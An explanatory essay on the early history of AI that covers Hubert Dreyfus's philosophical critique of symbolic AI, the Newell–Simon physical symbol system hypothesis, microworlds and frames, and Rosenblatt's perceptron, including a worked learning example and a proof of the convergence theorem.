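# Dreyfus's Critique of Symbolic AI and the Collapse of Perceptron Research

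## What were the two approaches to artificial intelligence in the 1950s?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research started in the 1950s from two ideas of how to make a machine intelligent. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Connectionism builds it from networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory first described in 1957. Both approaches looked promising in the early 1960s. By 1970 symbolic AI had nearly all the funding, graduate programmes and journals, and work on perceptrons had dwindled to a few poorly funded projects.

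Researchers have disagreed ever since about why neural networks lost favor. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and longtime critic of symbolic AI, took part in the reopening with his brother Stuart, who taught industrial engineering and operations research, also at Berkeley. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) attributes the outcome more to philosophical prejudice than to results, and argues that the choice between the two approaches was open again.

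Much of their argument concerns Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a laboratory at MIT devoted to symbolic AI. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) describes mathematically what the simpler perceptrons could and could not compute, and many people credit or blame it for the end of perceptron research. Papert, a mathematician, admitted in *One AI or Many?* that he was not a neutral observer of connectionism, because the standard history gave him a part in what he called a romantic story.

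### Symbols and rules

A digital computer contains only patterns of bits. In the 1950s, most of the computer field treated these patterns as numbers and measured a computation by how many multiplications it required, while people in AI treated them as symbols. Newell (1983) recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that people in AI were proud of programs that could prove theorems or play games without a single multiplication.

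A symbol in this sense is a pattern that stands for something, and a rule is an instruction for turning some arrangements of symbols into others. Let P stand for "it is raining" and Q for "the street is wet". A program can store the expression "if P then Q" together with a general rule for adding B whenever the memory holds both "if A then B" and A. Given P, the program adds Q. It does this by matching the shapes of the expressions, so it would do the same if P and Q stood for facts about chess.

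Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and Herbert Simon, who taught at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, turned this idea into a working program with their RAND colleague J. C. Shaw. Newell and Simon conceived the program, the Logic Theorist, in December 1955, according to *Allen Newell*, a memoir from the US National Academies. It proved theorems in the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Trying every possible sequence of steps is hopeless because the number of sequences multiplies with each step, so the program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that may lead towards a proof but do not guarantee one. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 RAND report that specified the program, likens these heuristics to methods that psychologists had observed in human problem solvers. By 1956, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus acknowledge, Newell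 and Simon had a computer solving simple puzzles and proving theorems.

Twenty years later, in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) stated the general claim behind this work. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. The machine *interprets* an expression when it carries out one of its own processes that the expression designates. All general-purpose computers closely resemble such a system.

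The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence, including the human brain, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence with the scope of human action, where behaviour in any real situation suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

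Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, and looked separately for evidence that symbol manipulation was sufficient for intelligence and that it was necessary. The evidence on sufficiency came from programs that performed intelligent tasks, and the evidence on necessity came from psychological studies in which researchers tried to reproduce people's problem solving with symbol-manipulating programs. An intelligent network that contained no symbols would refute necessity but not sufficiency, so a researcher could accept everything the Logic Theorist had demonstrated and still think the brain worked in some other way. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of rival theories in their favour. They considered behaviourism and Gestalt psychology as rivals, but did not mention perceptrons in that passage.

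### Units, weights and learning

Connectionism began with a simplified model of the neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) started from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not, much as a proposition is either true or false, and applied propositional logic to networks of neurons. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* traces the work to a collaboration between the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts.

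Their neuron is the ancestor of the threshold unit. Such a unit receives several inputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ, each of them 1 or 0 in the simplest case. Each connection has a weight w, a number that gives its strength. The unit multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a fixed threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

With two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it compute "or". A unit with a single input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes "not". Networks of these units can compute more complicated logical functions, and McCulloch and Pitts showed that for any logical expression satisfying certain conditions, there is a network that behaves as the expression describes.

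Someone still has to design a McCulloch-Pitts network. Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) lists, among the assumptions of the 1943 model, that the structure of the net does not change with time. (Another is that one active inhibitory connection silences a neuron, whereas a negative weight in the later threshold unit only counts against firing.) The network can keep a memory as activity circulating around a loop, but experience does not change its connections.

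The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 how such a mark might arise. He suggested that when cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some growth or metabolic change makes A more effective at firing B. People often shorten this to "neurons that fire together wire together". Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, objects that the order matters, because A has to fire just before B to help B fire.

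Modern neural network terms also apply to these early models. A *unit* is one simplified neuron. *Input units* receive a pattern, such as the light and dark points of an image, and *output units* give the network's answer. All other units are *hidden units*. *Training* replaces programming. Someone collects a representative sample of inputs paired with the desired outputs, and, as Olazaran explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network produces the wrong output.

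Units are usually arranged in *layers*, each feeding the next, but writers count the layers differently. Rosenblatt counted layers of units, so a perceptron with sensory, association and response units had three. Later writers often call much the same machine a one-layer perceptron, because only one set of connections, those leading to the response units, changed during training. Discussions of Minsky and Papert now usually follow the later count, by which a *multilayer network* has hidden units and more than one layer of adjustable weights.

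### Why Rosenblatt began with learning

*The Perceptron* (1958), Rosenblatt's first journal article on the subject, contrasts two views of memory. On the first, the brain stores coded copies of what it has perceived, and a scientist who knew the code could in principle read the memories back, as one develops a photographic negative. Rosenblatt took the opposite position, which he called "connectionist". On this view, there may be no copy to read. Learning changes the pathways between cells, and an experience leaves behind a preference for one response over another. The brain can then recognize a new stimulus without searching a store of past images, because the stimulus travels along the altered pathways.

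This account of memory influenced how Rosenblatt thought models should be built. In 1962 he distinguished two approaches. In the *monotypic* approach, a theorist decides what function the brain performs, such as comparing an image with a stored standard, and then designs a network of artificial neurons to perform it. In the *genotypic* approach, the theorist sets rules that generate a whole class of networks, partly at random, and then uses analysis and experiment to discover what functions networks of that class can perform.

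Rosenblatt gave several reasons for preferring the genotypic procedure. Psychologists did not know the functions of any animal's brain well enough to write them down as a specification. Networks designed to meet a specification often needed more neurons than a real nervous system has, and wiring so exact that a single wrong connection could stop some of them working. The designer also learned little from the finished network, since its behaviour was already in the specification. In a remark quoted by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Rosenblatt said that other theorists asked what logical structure a system must have to show some property X, whereas he asked "what kind of a system can evolve property X?" He thought that one could sometimes answer his question without answering theirs.

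The two approaches used different mathematics. Symbolic logic suits a machine whose every connection is known. Rosenblatt used probability theory for networks specified only in outline, with many connections made at random.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus present this reasoning as a reply to symbolic AI, and it does apply to Newell and Simon, who decided what their program should achieve and then wrote the rules. But the theorists Rosenblatt criticised at length in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, including McCulloch and Pitts, also built neural networks. Brain modellers therefore disagreed with one another, as well as with symbolic AI researchers, about whether to specify behaviour first or let it develop. Rosenblatt denied that he was mainly trying to invent devices for artificial intelligence, and wrote that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model". His machines competed with symbolic programs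 for attention and funds, but he used them to study partly different questions.

### How the field divided

Minsky's early career shows how loose the boundary between the two approaches was. In 1951, as a graduate student, he built SNARC, a learning machine made of artificial neurons. Liu says it had 40 neurons and thinks it was a network version of Theseus, Claude Shannon's maze-solving robot rat. Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis described many networks for computing particular logical functions. In an interview published in 1981, he recalled hoping that a big enough network with enough memory loops "might get lucky" and learn to envision things. He concluded that either the idea was bad or the machine would need thousands or millions of neurons, which he could not afford. He was recalling this decades later, after he had long been a leader of symbolic AI, but his worry about cost is believable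 because he had already built a small network.

Rosenblatt also had trouble classifying Minsky. In 1958 he listed Minsky among the designers of brain models based on logic. In a 1962 book he listed Minsky among the theorists who shared his own preference for probability, but he also recommended one of Minsky's articles as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition".

According to Newell, through the early 1960s everyone working on mechanical accounts of the mind knew about everyone else's work and went to the same conferences. He called it "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". Researchers combined views on four issues in many ways, and the field divided as those views settled into two combinations.

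| Issue | Network and pattern-recognition researchers | Symbolic AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Continuous variables | Symbols and programs |
| Main task | Recognition | Problem solving |
| Source of ideas | Neurophysiology | Psychology |
| Aim | Systems that learn | Systems that perform a task |

The positions in each column do not logically follow from one another. Someone could build a symbolic program that learns, or be interested in psychology and study networks, as Rosenblatt did. Newell argues that researchers' choice of system led them to the other positions. Letters and spoken words are easiest to recognise using quantities that vary smoothly, such as the strength of a signal or a connection, whereas a proof or a chess game divides naturally into discrete steps. An interest in psychology became associated with symbolic systems for a similar reason. The dominant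 psychology of the 1950s described behaviour as links between stimulus and response, which resembles a network more than a program, but AI researchers brought symbolic systems into psychology once their programs had begun solving the kinds of problem that people solve by thinking.

Newell warned that he was a partisan in some of this history and that his dates were approximate. He also used "AI" to mean only the symbolic side, which makes the separation look tidier than it may have felt to people on the other side. But he could point out that researchers who worked with continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, while those who worked with symbols ended up in the new computer science departments. Newell judged the division essentially complete by 1965. In 1971 the organisers of the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in London, decided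 to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

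## Why did Hubert Dreyfus think symbolic AI would fail?

Hubert Dreyfus thought that people cope with everyday situations through skills and shared habits, and that nobody could turn these into the facts and rules that a symbolic program needs. He believed this before he had a satisfactory argument for it. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third version of his best-known book, Dreyfus (1992) called his work since 1965 "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition". The intuition came from reading the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein. It applied only to symbolic programs, and Dreyfus accepted that a machine working on other principles, as he thought the brain did, might be intelligent.

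### Simon's predictions and the chess match

In the early 1960s Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT. Some of his students, who also studied with Minsky, told him that AI researchers were about to solve the problems of perception and understanding he was lecturing on. His brother Stuart was working at RAND at the time, and RAND hired Hubert as a consultant to assess Newell and Simon's research. Brey (2001) writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised the resulting paper and that RAND released it over their objections.

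Dreyfus (1965) opened *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* with four predictions that Simon had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus compared these predictions with the field's record. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A geometry program had delighted one reviewer with a "new" proof about isosceles triangles that historians trace to Pappus, around AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus called the field's most unequivocal failure.

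In each area he examined, Dreyfus saw quick success on simple cases and then unexpected difficulty. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. More of the same work would never have helped the alchemists, because chemical methods cannot change one metal into another.

The comparison explains how a field could stall permanently, but does not show whether AI had. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that the apparent stagnation was a sign of maturity. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later advances came from specialists who could not have built one. Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus drew most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of the earliest papers, which could include early successes but no later ones, and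 judged all digital computers by "the puny machines of the first decade".

Dreyfus had gone further than complaining about slow progress. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and forecast what computers would do in each.

| Area | Examples | Forecast in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach |
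| Simple formal | Logic, noughts and crosses, checkers | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent |

Papert attacked Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, which gives 7²⁰, or roughly 80,000 trillion, sequences of that length. A computer examining a million sequences per second would need about 2,500 years. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant "up to twenty", but then checkers would differ from chess only in degree.

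In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus himself to play MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. A computing newsletter printed the moves beside his statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but the same report had said that computers were near the boundary of what they could achieve, and that optimism "borders on self-delusion". Papert argued that if MacHack was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable. If it was not, Papert said, the boundary lay somewhere beyond the chess ability of most people, and researchers had no reason to feel deluded.

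Simon's forecast was also wrong. No computer was world chess champion in 1967, and none had become champion by 1985, when Science 85 profiled Dreyfus in *The Black Knight of A.I*. Simon's and Dreyfus's predictions about chess don't settle their larger dispute, because chess has fixed rules and a complete list of the facts that can matter. Dreyfus's more important claim was that everyday life has no such list.

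In 1965, Dreyfus used a bet on a horse race to illustrate why he thought symbolic AI would fail. A gambler usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just argued with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that worked from a fixed list would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus thought people keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining them one by one.

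Papert answered that people miss things too. He called Dreyfus's argument the "superhuman human fallacy" because it faulted machines for not being infallible, when no gambler is either. Papert's reply refutes the claim that a machine isn't intelligent if it sometimes overlooks something, but it doesn't explain how a gambler who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it matters, without first considering thousands of irrelevant facts. Most of Dreyfus's later work is about this ability.

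### The four assumptions

The 1965 report traced the field's optimism to one "associationist assumption", that all thinking consists of separate, definite operations. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) instead identified four assumptions and said that researchers treated each as an axiom when it was only a hypothesis.

The *biological assumption* is that the brain, usually at the level of its neurons, processes information with some equivalent of on/off switches. Dreyfus regarded this as a scientific claim that the evidence had made outdated. Nerve impulses are all-or-nothing, but if the information lies in how fast a neuron fires, the brain works with continuous quantities, as an analogue computer does. Even a digital brain might be a mass of randomly connected neurons, like a perceptron, which would not support the case for programs built from heuristics. Newell and Simon could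 concede all of this, because they had written that their approach did not assume any likeness between the hardware of brains and computers.

The *psychological assumption* is that the mind, whatever the brain is made of, processes pieces of information according to formal rules. One argument for it was that a digital computer can simulate any process that someone can describe exactly, so thinking must be a kind of computing. Dreyfus had already answered this in 1965 with the example of ions in a solution. A computer can calculate step by step how the solution will reach equilibrium, but the solution does not calculate anything or pass through those steps. The same could be true of thought. This removes one reason to believe the assumption but does not show that it is false. Newell and Simon's psychological studies still gave it some support, because a program's steps partly matched what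 people said as they solved problems. Dreyfus agreed that people sometimes work like a digital computer, but thought they do so within a wider process of another kind.

The *epistemological assumption* is that all human knowledge can be expressed as logical relations, whether or not the mind stores it that way. Symbolic AI depended on this assumption most because, as Brey explains, if it were true, a program could reproduce intelligent behaviour even if human thought worked differently. Researchers took encouragement from physics, which describes the motion of bodies with a few exact laws. But a child learns how water and sand behave by playing with them for years, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that this competence may not rest on any theory. Dreyfus also argued that rules about human behaviour hold only if everything else is equal, and that no one can fully specify what "everything else"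 includes.

The *ontological assumption* is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation. A digital computer can take in the world only as such facts. Dreyfus objected that what counts as a fact depends on why someone is asking. Roger Schank of Yale, who wrote programs to understand stories, described events with a small set of primitive acts. One of these was PTRANS, a change in an object's location. Dreyfus asked whether a man standing still in a lift on a moving ocean liner is an example of PTRANS, and whether everyone is, since the Earth circles the Sun. A programmer can settle such questions by deciding in advance what the descriptions are for, and Dreyfus agreed that Schank's primitives worked under that condition. But he thought that in everyday life the purposes are not decided in advance.

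### What Dreyfus took from Wittgenstein and Heidegger

Wittgenstein once defended a view much like the ontological assumption. In the *Tractatus*, he described the world as a totality of independent facts, built from simple objects. He then spent years looking for these facts and objects but failed to find them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he concluded that it makes no sense to speak "absolutely" of the simple parts of a chair. A removal firm might count a seat and four legs, while a chemist might count molecules. Each division suits a purpose, so no list of parts is correct independently of any purpose. On Dreyfus's reading, symbolic AI researchers were looking for just such a purpose-independent list, because their programs needed basic symbols to start from.

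Heidegger's example was a hammer. Anyone can describe a hammer by its weight and shape, but a carpenter at work uses a skill without consulting a description. The hammer makes sense as a tool because there are also nails and boards, something to build, and people whose trade is building. Heidegger called this whole setting a world. He held that neither the skill nor the setting has to be present in the carpenter's mind as a set of facts.

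Dreyfus applied the idea to chairs. A chair is something to sit on only because human knees bend as they do and people use tables. Understanding chairs includes knowing how to sit at a job interview and how to sit in a bar. He thought people absorb this knowledge by growing up around chairs and people sitting in them, and that hardly anyone could put it into words.

All of this describes how things seem to a competent person, and Papert had warned in 1968 against drawing conclusions about the underlying machinery from such descriptions. His view of a clear blue sky, he wrote, contained no sign of the mosaic of separate cells in his retina. Similarly, a carpenter's brain might follow rules the carpenter knows nothing about. To answer this objection, Dreyfus had to show that rules could not produce competent behavior, whether or not anyone was aware of them.

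### The argument from context

His fullest attempt appeared in a new introduction to the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*. Together with his earlier and later statements of the case, it comes to this:

1. Any everyday situation contains indefinitely many facts, and only a few of them matter.
2. Which facts matter depends on the context.
3. A symbolic program can represent a context only as further facts, with rules for using them.
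4. Those facts and rules also apply only in some contexts, so the program needs still more facts to tell it when to use them, and this has no end.
5. People act sensibly without completing an endless series, so their understanding must rest on something other than facts and rules.
6. It rests on know-how, which people acquire through practice, and nobody can convert know-how into facts and rules.
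7. A program that has only facts and rules will therefore lack everyday understanding.

By the 1970s, AI researchers had run into the common-sense knowledge problem, the difficulty of writing down what people take for granted. Dreyfus thought even the name was a mistake, because it implied that common sense was a body of knowledge that someone could write down.

Dreyfus's main example came from Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's who was trying to make a program understand children's stories. In one story, Penny and Janet shop for presents on Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, but Penny tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. A reader knows that "it" means the new kite, although Jack's old kite is the last one mentioned. Papert and a colleague, Goldstein, proposed giving the program general knowledge about birthdays, including the rule that a person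 who has one of something does not want another.

Dreyfus tried to complete that rule. It is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies, so the program needs a list of exceptions. But the exceptions have exceptions too. One cookie is enough if it is three feet wide, and a thousand marbles are too many for most children, though a child who loves marbles would be glad to have them. Papert and Goldstein expected the story to mention anything unusual, but Dreyfus replied that it often would not. If Janet had bought marbles, no storyteller would explain that children like to have more than one.

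The example shows that the list has no natural end, but not that a program must reach the end. A program that handled two or three layers of exceptions might understand nearly every story about presents, and human readers would have trouble with some of the rest. Minsky and Papert took this view of a similar story, in which a girl offers a lollipop for a ball. After listing dozens of concepts that a reader needs, they wrote that the list "is not endless. It is only large". Dreyfus called this belief totally unjustified. He had a strong case against a complete theory of common sense, but only experience could show whether an incomplete one would be enough.

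Dreyfus also saw a difficulty in recognising the context in the first place. Suppose a program comes across well-dressed babies and people presenting new toys. It must decide whether this is more like a birthday party or a beauty contest. To compare the cases, it has to know which features are relevant, but their relevance depends on which kind of event it is. A program could escape this circle by guessing, checking the guess and trying again. Dreyfus thought this was inefficient, and implausible as an account of how people think. An engineer who only wanted a working program could ignore the implausibility, but not the inefficiency if there were many possible guesses. Dreyfus wrote that only further research would show whether the obstacle was one of principle.

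### Microworlds and frames

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, researchers at MIT tried to avoid the problem by working on *microworlds*, small artificial domains in which the programmer could list everything relevant. The most admired result was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that carried out English commands such as "pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of toy blocks. The researchers hoped to make such domains more realistic and join them together until they covered ordinary life.

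SHRDLU could also answer questions about which blocks it owned. Simon, an opponent of Dreyfus, pointed out that it did this by checking whether a block carried the label "owned". Simon thought a program would understand owning if it could recall how it got a box or look for a receipt, and if it treated its own boxes differently from other people's. Dreyfus went further and argued that owning is a practice within a community, so a computer that has no place in the community cannot own anything or understand what owning is. Someone could build a program and try Simon's tests on it, but Dreyfus's condition is much harder to test, and a critic could fairly ask what a program would have to do to meet it.

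Dreyfus also argued that joining microworlds together would not produce an understanding of everyday life. Physicists can study a simple system and add complications later because the same basic elements and laws apply throughout. Dreyfus denied that everyday life has this structure. In his view, the worlds of business and theatre make sense only to people who already understand ordinary human concerns, so that understanding cannot be built out of them. He thought a microworld lacked even this connection to ordinary concerns, and he called it a "universe" of related facts to distinguish it from a world.

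The programs did prove hard to extend. Adolfo Guzman and David Waltz wrote programs that identified the solid blocks shown in a line drawing. These relied on how straight edges meet at corners, so they did not work on curved objects. A 1975 MIT research proposal stated that extending abilities like SHRDLU's to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward". An earlier proposal had given a more practical reason, that the details of Winograd's program were too complex for others to build on. Still, Dreyfus had led people to expect this outcome. Winograd lost faith in the approach and, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, went on to teach Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

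In 1973 Minsky proposed representing ordinary situations directly, using *frames*. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top level holds what is always true of such situations. Below that are slots for details, which the program fills with default values until it has more specific information. The defaults in a birthday frame might include cake and presents, and the program would replace the cake if the story mentioned ice cream instead.

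Dreyfus recognised Minsky's design from the work of Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher. Husserl had held that the mind represents each type of object by a rule about what to expect of it, so someone who sees the front of a house expects it to have a back. The rule specifies some features that every object of the type must have and others that are likely but not necessary. These correspond closely to the top level and the defaults of Minsky's frames. Husserl spent more than twenty years trying to write out such rules for everyday objects. He found that each rule had to include more and more of a person's understanding of the world, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task". Minsky wrote in an early draft on frames that a minimal system would need knowledge of causes, time, purposes and places. Dreyfus predicted that Minsky would find his task endless too.

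Dreyfus thought frames improved on earlier programs, which had no expectations, but he doubted that they could capture even what a chair is. Minsky had suggested identifying unusual chairs as "something one can sit on", and Dreyfus answered that this also describes saddles, thrones and toilets. He made the same complaint about Schank's *scripts*, which listed the normal steps of activities such as eating in a restaurant. A program might follow a story about a meal and still be unable to determine whether the waitress wore clothes, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear.

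Schank told Science 85 that AI researchers had an advantage over the philosophers because they could test their theories on a computer. That is a reasonable answer to the comparison with Husserl, since his failure to finish his project does not prove that no one could. But the comparison did show where researchers could expect trouble, and by the mid-1970s many of them had run into it.

### The five stages of skill

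The weakest part of Dreyfus's case was his claim that nobody can convert know-how into rules. He admitted in 1992 that he had been unable to justify it for years. Someone could agree that common sense consists of skills and still hold that each skill is a set of rules the brain follows unconsciously.

Under a contract with the US Air Force, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart interviewed fighter pilots and studied data on chess players. They concluded that people acquire a skill in five stages, which they described in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Beginners at chess apply rules to features that anyone can pick out, such as the value of the pieces on each side. With some experience, they notice features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. Competent players choose a goal and look at the board with it in mind. Proficient players see at once where a position is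 heading. Experts find that the move simply occurs to them.

Dreyfus thought people rely on rules mainly in the early stages of learning a skill. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of programs that imitated experts, argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this was like saying cyclists who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

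The reply shows that Feigenbaum's conclusion does not follow, but it could still be true. Critics of *Mind over Machine* said that the brothers had described what expertise feels like, but that symbol manipulation was still the only known explanation of how it works. The brothers had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match each new situation as a whole against them. Hubert later called the idea vague and implausible, since no one had found anything like a hologram in the brain. Neural networks eventually gave the brothers a better example of skill without stored rules.

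### Arguments and bets

Dreyfus gave arguments for two of his claims: that relevance depends on context, and that rules about what is normal need further rules to say when they apply. A critic has to find fault with his examples or explain where the series of rules stops. He inferred that people rely on know-how from the fact that they manage without an endless list of rules. This is plausible, but people might instead rely on a large, incomplete set of unconscious rules. He was predicting the results of future research when he claimed that no one would ever put know-how into symbols and that programs would not get by without it.

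Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that no one had proved symbolic AI impossible. In 1979 he had conceded that there might be no argument against the belief that facts can capture the background of everyday life, because a program could store any fact he cited about that background. He had also accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, although he thought this hopeless in practice. So even if know-how does not consist of rules, a digital computer might still be able to have it.

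Researchers therefore answered his history of the field's disappointments by saying that slow progress does not show impossibility. Papert said that poor theories, small budgets and a shortage of talented people, among other obstacles, could explain the slow progress, and complained that Dreyfus jumped straight to an absolute limit. Robert Wilensky, who ran the AI laboratory at Berkeley, asked Science 85, "why say at this stage that it's going to fail?" Dreyfus thought that the burden of proof lay with those who assumed it would work. He admitted that his position was the riskier one, because his opponents could always say they needed more time. He told the magazine he would bet that the matter would be settled within twenty years, and his hunch was that nobody would still be trying by then.

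Few of the replies dealt with Dreyfus's central point about context. Papert wrote the longest, and stated that he would say relatively little about Dreyfus's picture of human beings. Simon dismissed the arguments as "garbage". In a passage that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, Newell identified the central objection as the claim that no one can analyse the context of human action into separate elements, and acknowledged that the published answers to Dreyfus had "simply not engaged this issue". Newell, who did not think Dreyfus was right, was reporting that the question had played no part in AI, whose researchers had gone on building programs without needing to answer it.

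## How did perceptrons learn, and what could they do?

Dreyfus's objections to symbolic programs did not apply to perceptrons, whose designers gave them no facts about the things they were meant to recognise.

### The standard machine

Rosenblatt studied many designs but proved the most about one he called the elementary perceptron. Its *sensory units* form a retina, a grid of light detectors that are each on or off. Each *association unit* receives connections from several sensory units, usually chosen at random. These connections have fixed weights, +1 if they excite the association unit and −1 if they inhibit it. Every association unit connects to a *response unit*, which gives the machine's answer. Learning changes only the weights of the connections to the response unit.

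Olazaran gives the example of an association unit with two exciting connections, one inhibiting connection and a threshold of 2. It switches on only when light falls on both exciting sensors and the inhibiting sensor is dark. The unit therefore detects a small feature of the image, though nobody chose the feature. The perceptron learns how much each unit's feature should count for or against an answer.

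Let x₁, x₂, … be the outputs of the association units for some image, each 1 or 0, and w₁, w₂, … their weights. The response unit is a threshold unit with its threshold set at 0. (An extra input x₀ that is always 1, with its own weight w₀, takes the place of an adjustable threshold.) If t is the correct answer and o is the machine's output, the learning rule is:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (t − o)xᵢ

When the answer is right, t − o is 0 and nothing changes. If the machine outputs 0 when it should output 1, the weight of every active connection increases by 1. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the weight of every active connection decreases by 1. The weights of inactive connections don't change, because those connections didn't contribute to the error.

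The rule can be run by hand on "or", where the output should be 1 if at least one of two inputs is on. All weights start at 0, and the trainer cycles through the patterns (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) in that order. The first pattern gives a sum of 0, so the output is 0, which is correct. The table lists the mistakes that follow.

| Mistake | Pattern (x₁, x₂) | Output | Correct answer | New w₁ | New w₂ | New w₀ |
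|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the fourth correction the sum is x₁ + x₂, which is greater than 0 exactly when at least one input is on. The machine makes no more mistakes, so the weights stop changing.

Rosenblatt also analysed a procedure that changed the weights every time an image appeared, whether or not the answer was right. This procedure could destroy a solution the machine had already found. If a trainer used it to teach the letters E and X, showing each as often as it occurs in English text, the many Es would push the shared weights so far that the machine might classify everything as an E.

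### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt's main theorem states that if some setting of the weights classifies every training image correctly, the error-correction rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The images can appear in any order, as long as each one keeps reappearing.

The usual modern proof also gives an upper limit on the number of mistakes. For each pattern x, let y be +1 if the correct answer is 1 and −1 otherwise. Each correction then adds yx to the list of weights w. Write w·x for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and |w| for the length of w, which is the square root of w·w. Suppose some list of weights u, scaled to length 1, classifies every pattern correctly, with y(u·x) always at least some positive number γ. Let R be the length of the longest pattern. If the weights start at 0, the machine makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

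The proof compares two quantities after k mistakes:

1. **u·w ≥ kγ.** Each correction adds y(u·x) to u·w, and this is at least γ.
2. **|w|² ≤ kR².** Each correction changes |w|² by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term cannot be positive, because the machine has just classified x wrongly, and the second is at most R².

Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed |w|. Therefore kγ ≤ R√k, which rearranges to k ≤ (R/γ)². The mistakes must stop because u·w grows at least in proportion to k, the number of mistakes, while |w| grows at most in proportion to √k.

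For "or", the longest pattern, counting x₀, is (1,1,1), so R² is 3. The largest possible γ is 1/3, given by weights of 2 and 2 on the inputs and −1 on x₀, all divided by 3. The bound is therefore 27 mistakes, and the run above made four. Rosenblatt's own bound had a different form that included the number of images, and he called it "generally quite poor" as an estimate. *Historical Context and Timeline* attributes the standard version to Novikoff in 1962.

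Rosenblatt admitted that his first published argument was not rigorous and thanked several colleagues for repairing it. He added in a footnote that a shorter proof proposed by Papert contained several logical errors. In an interview quoted by Olazaran, Minsky said that he had not believed the theorem at first and felt "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

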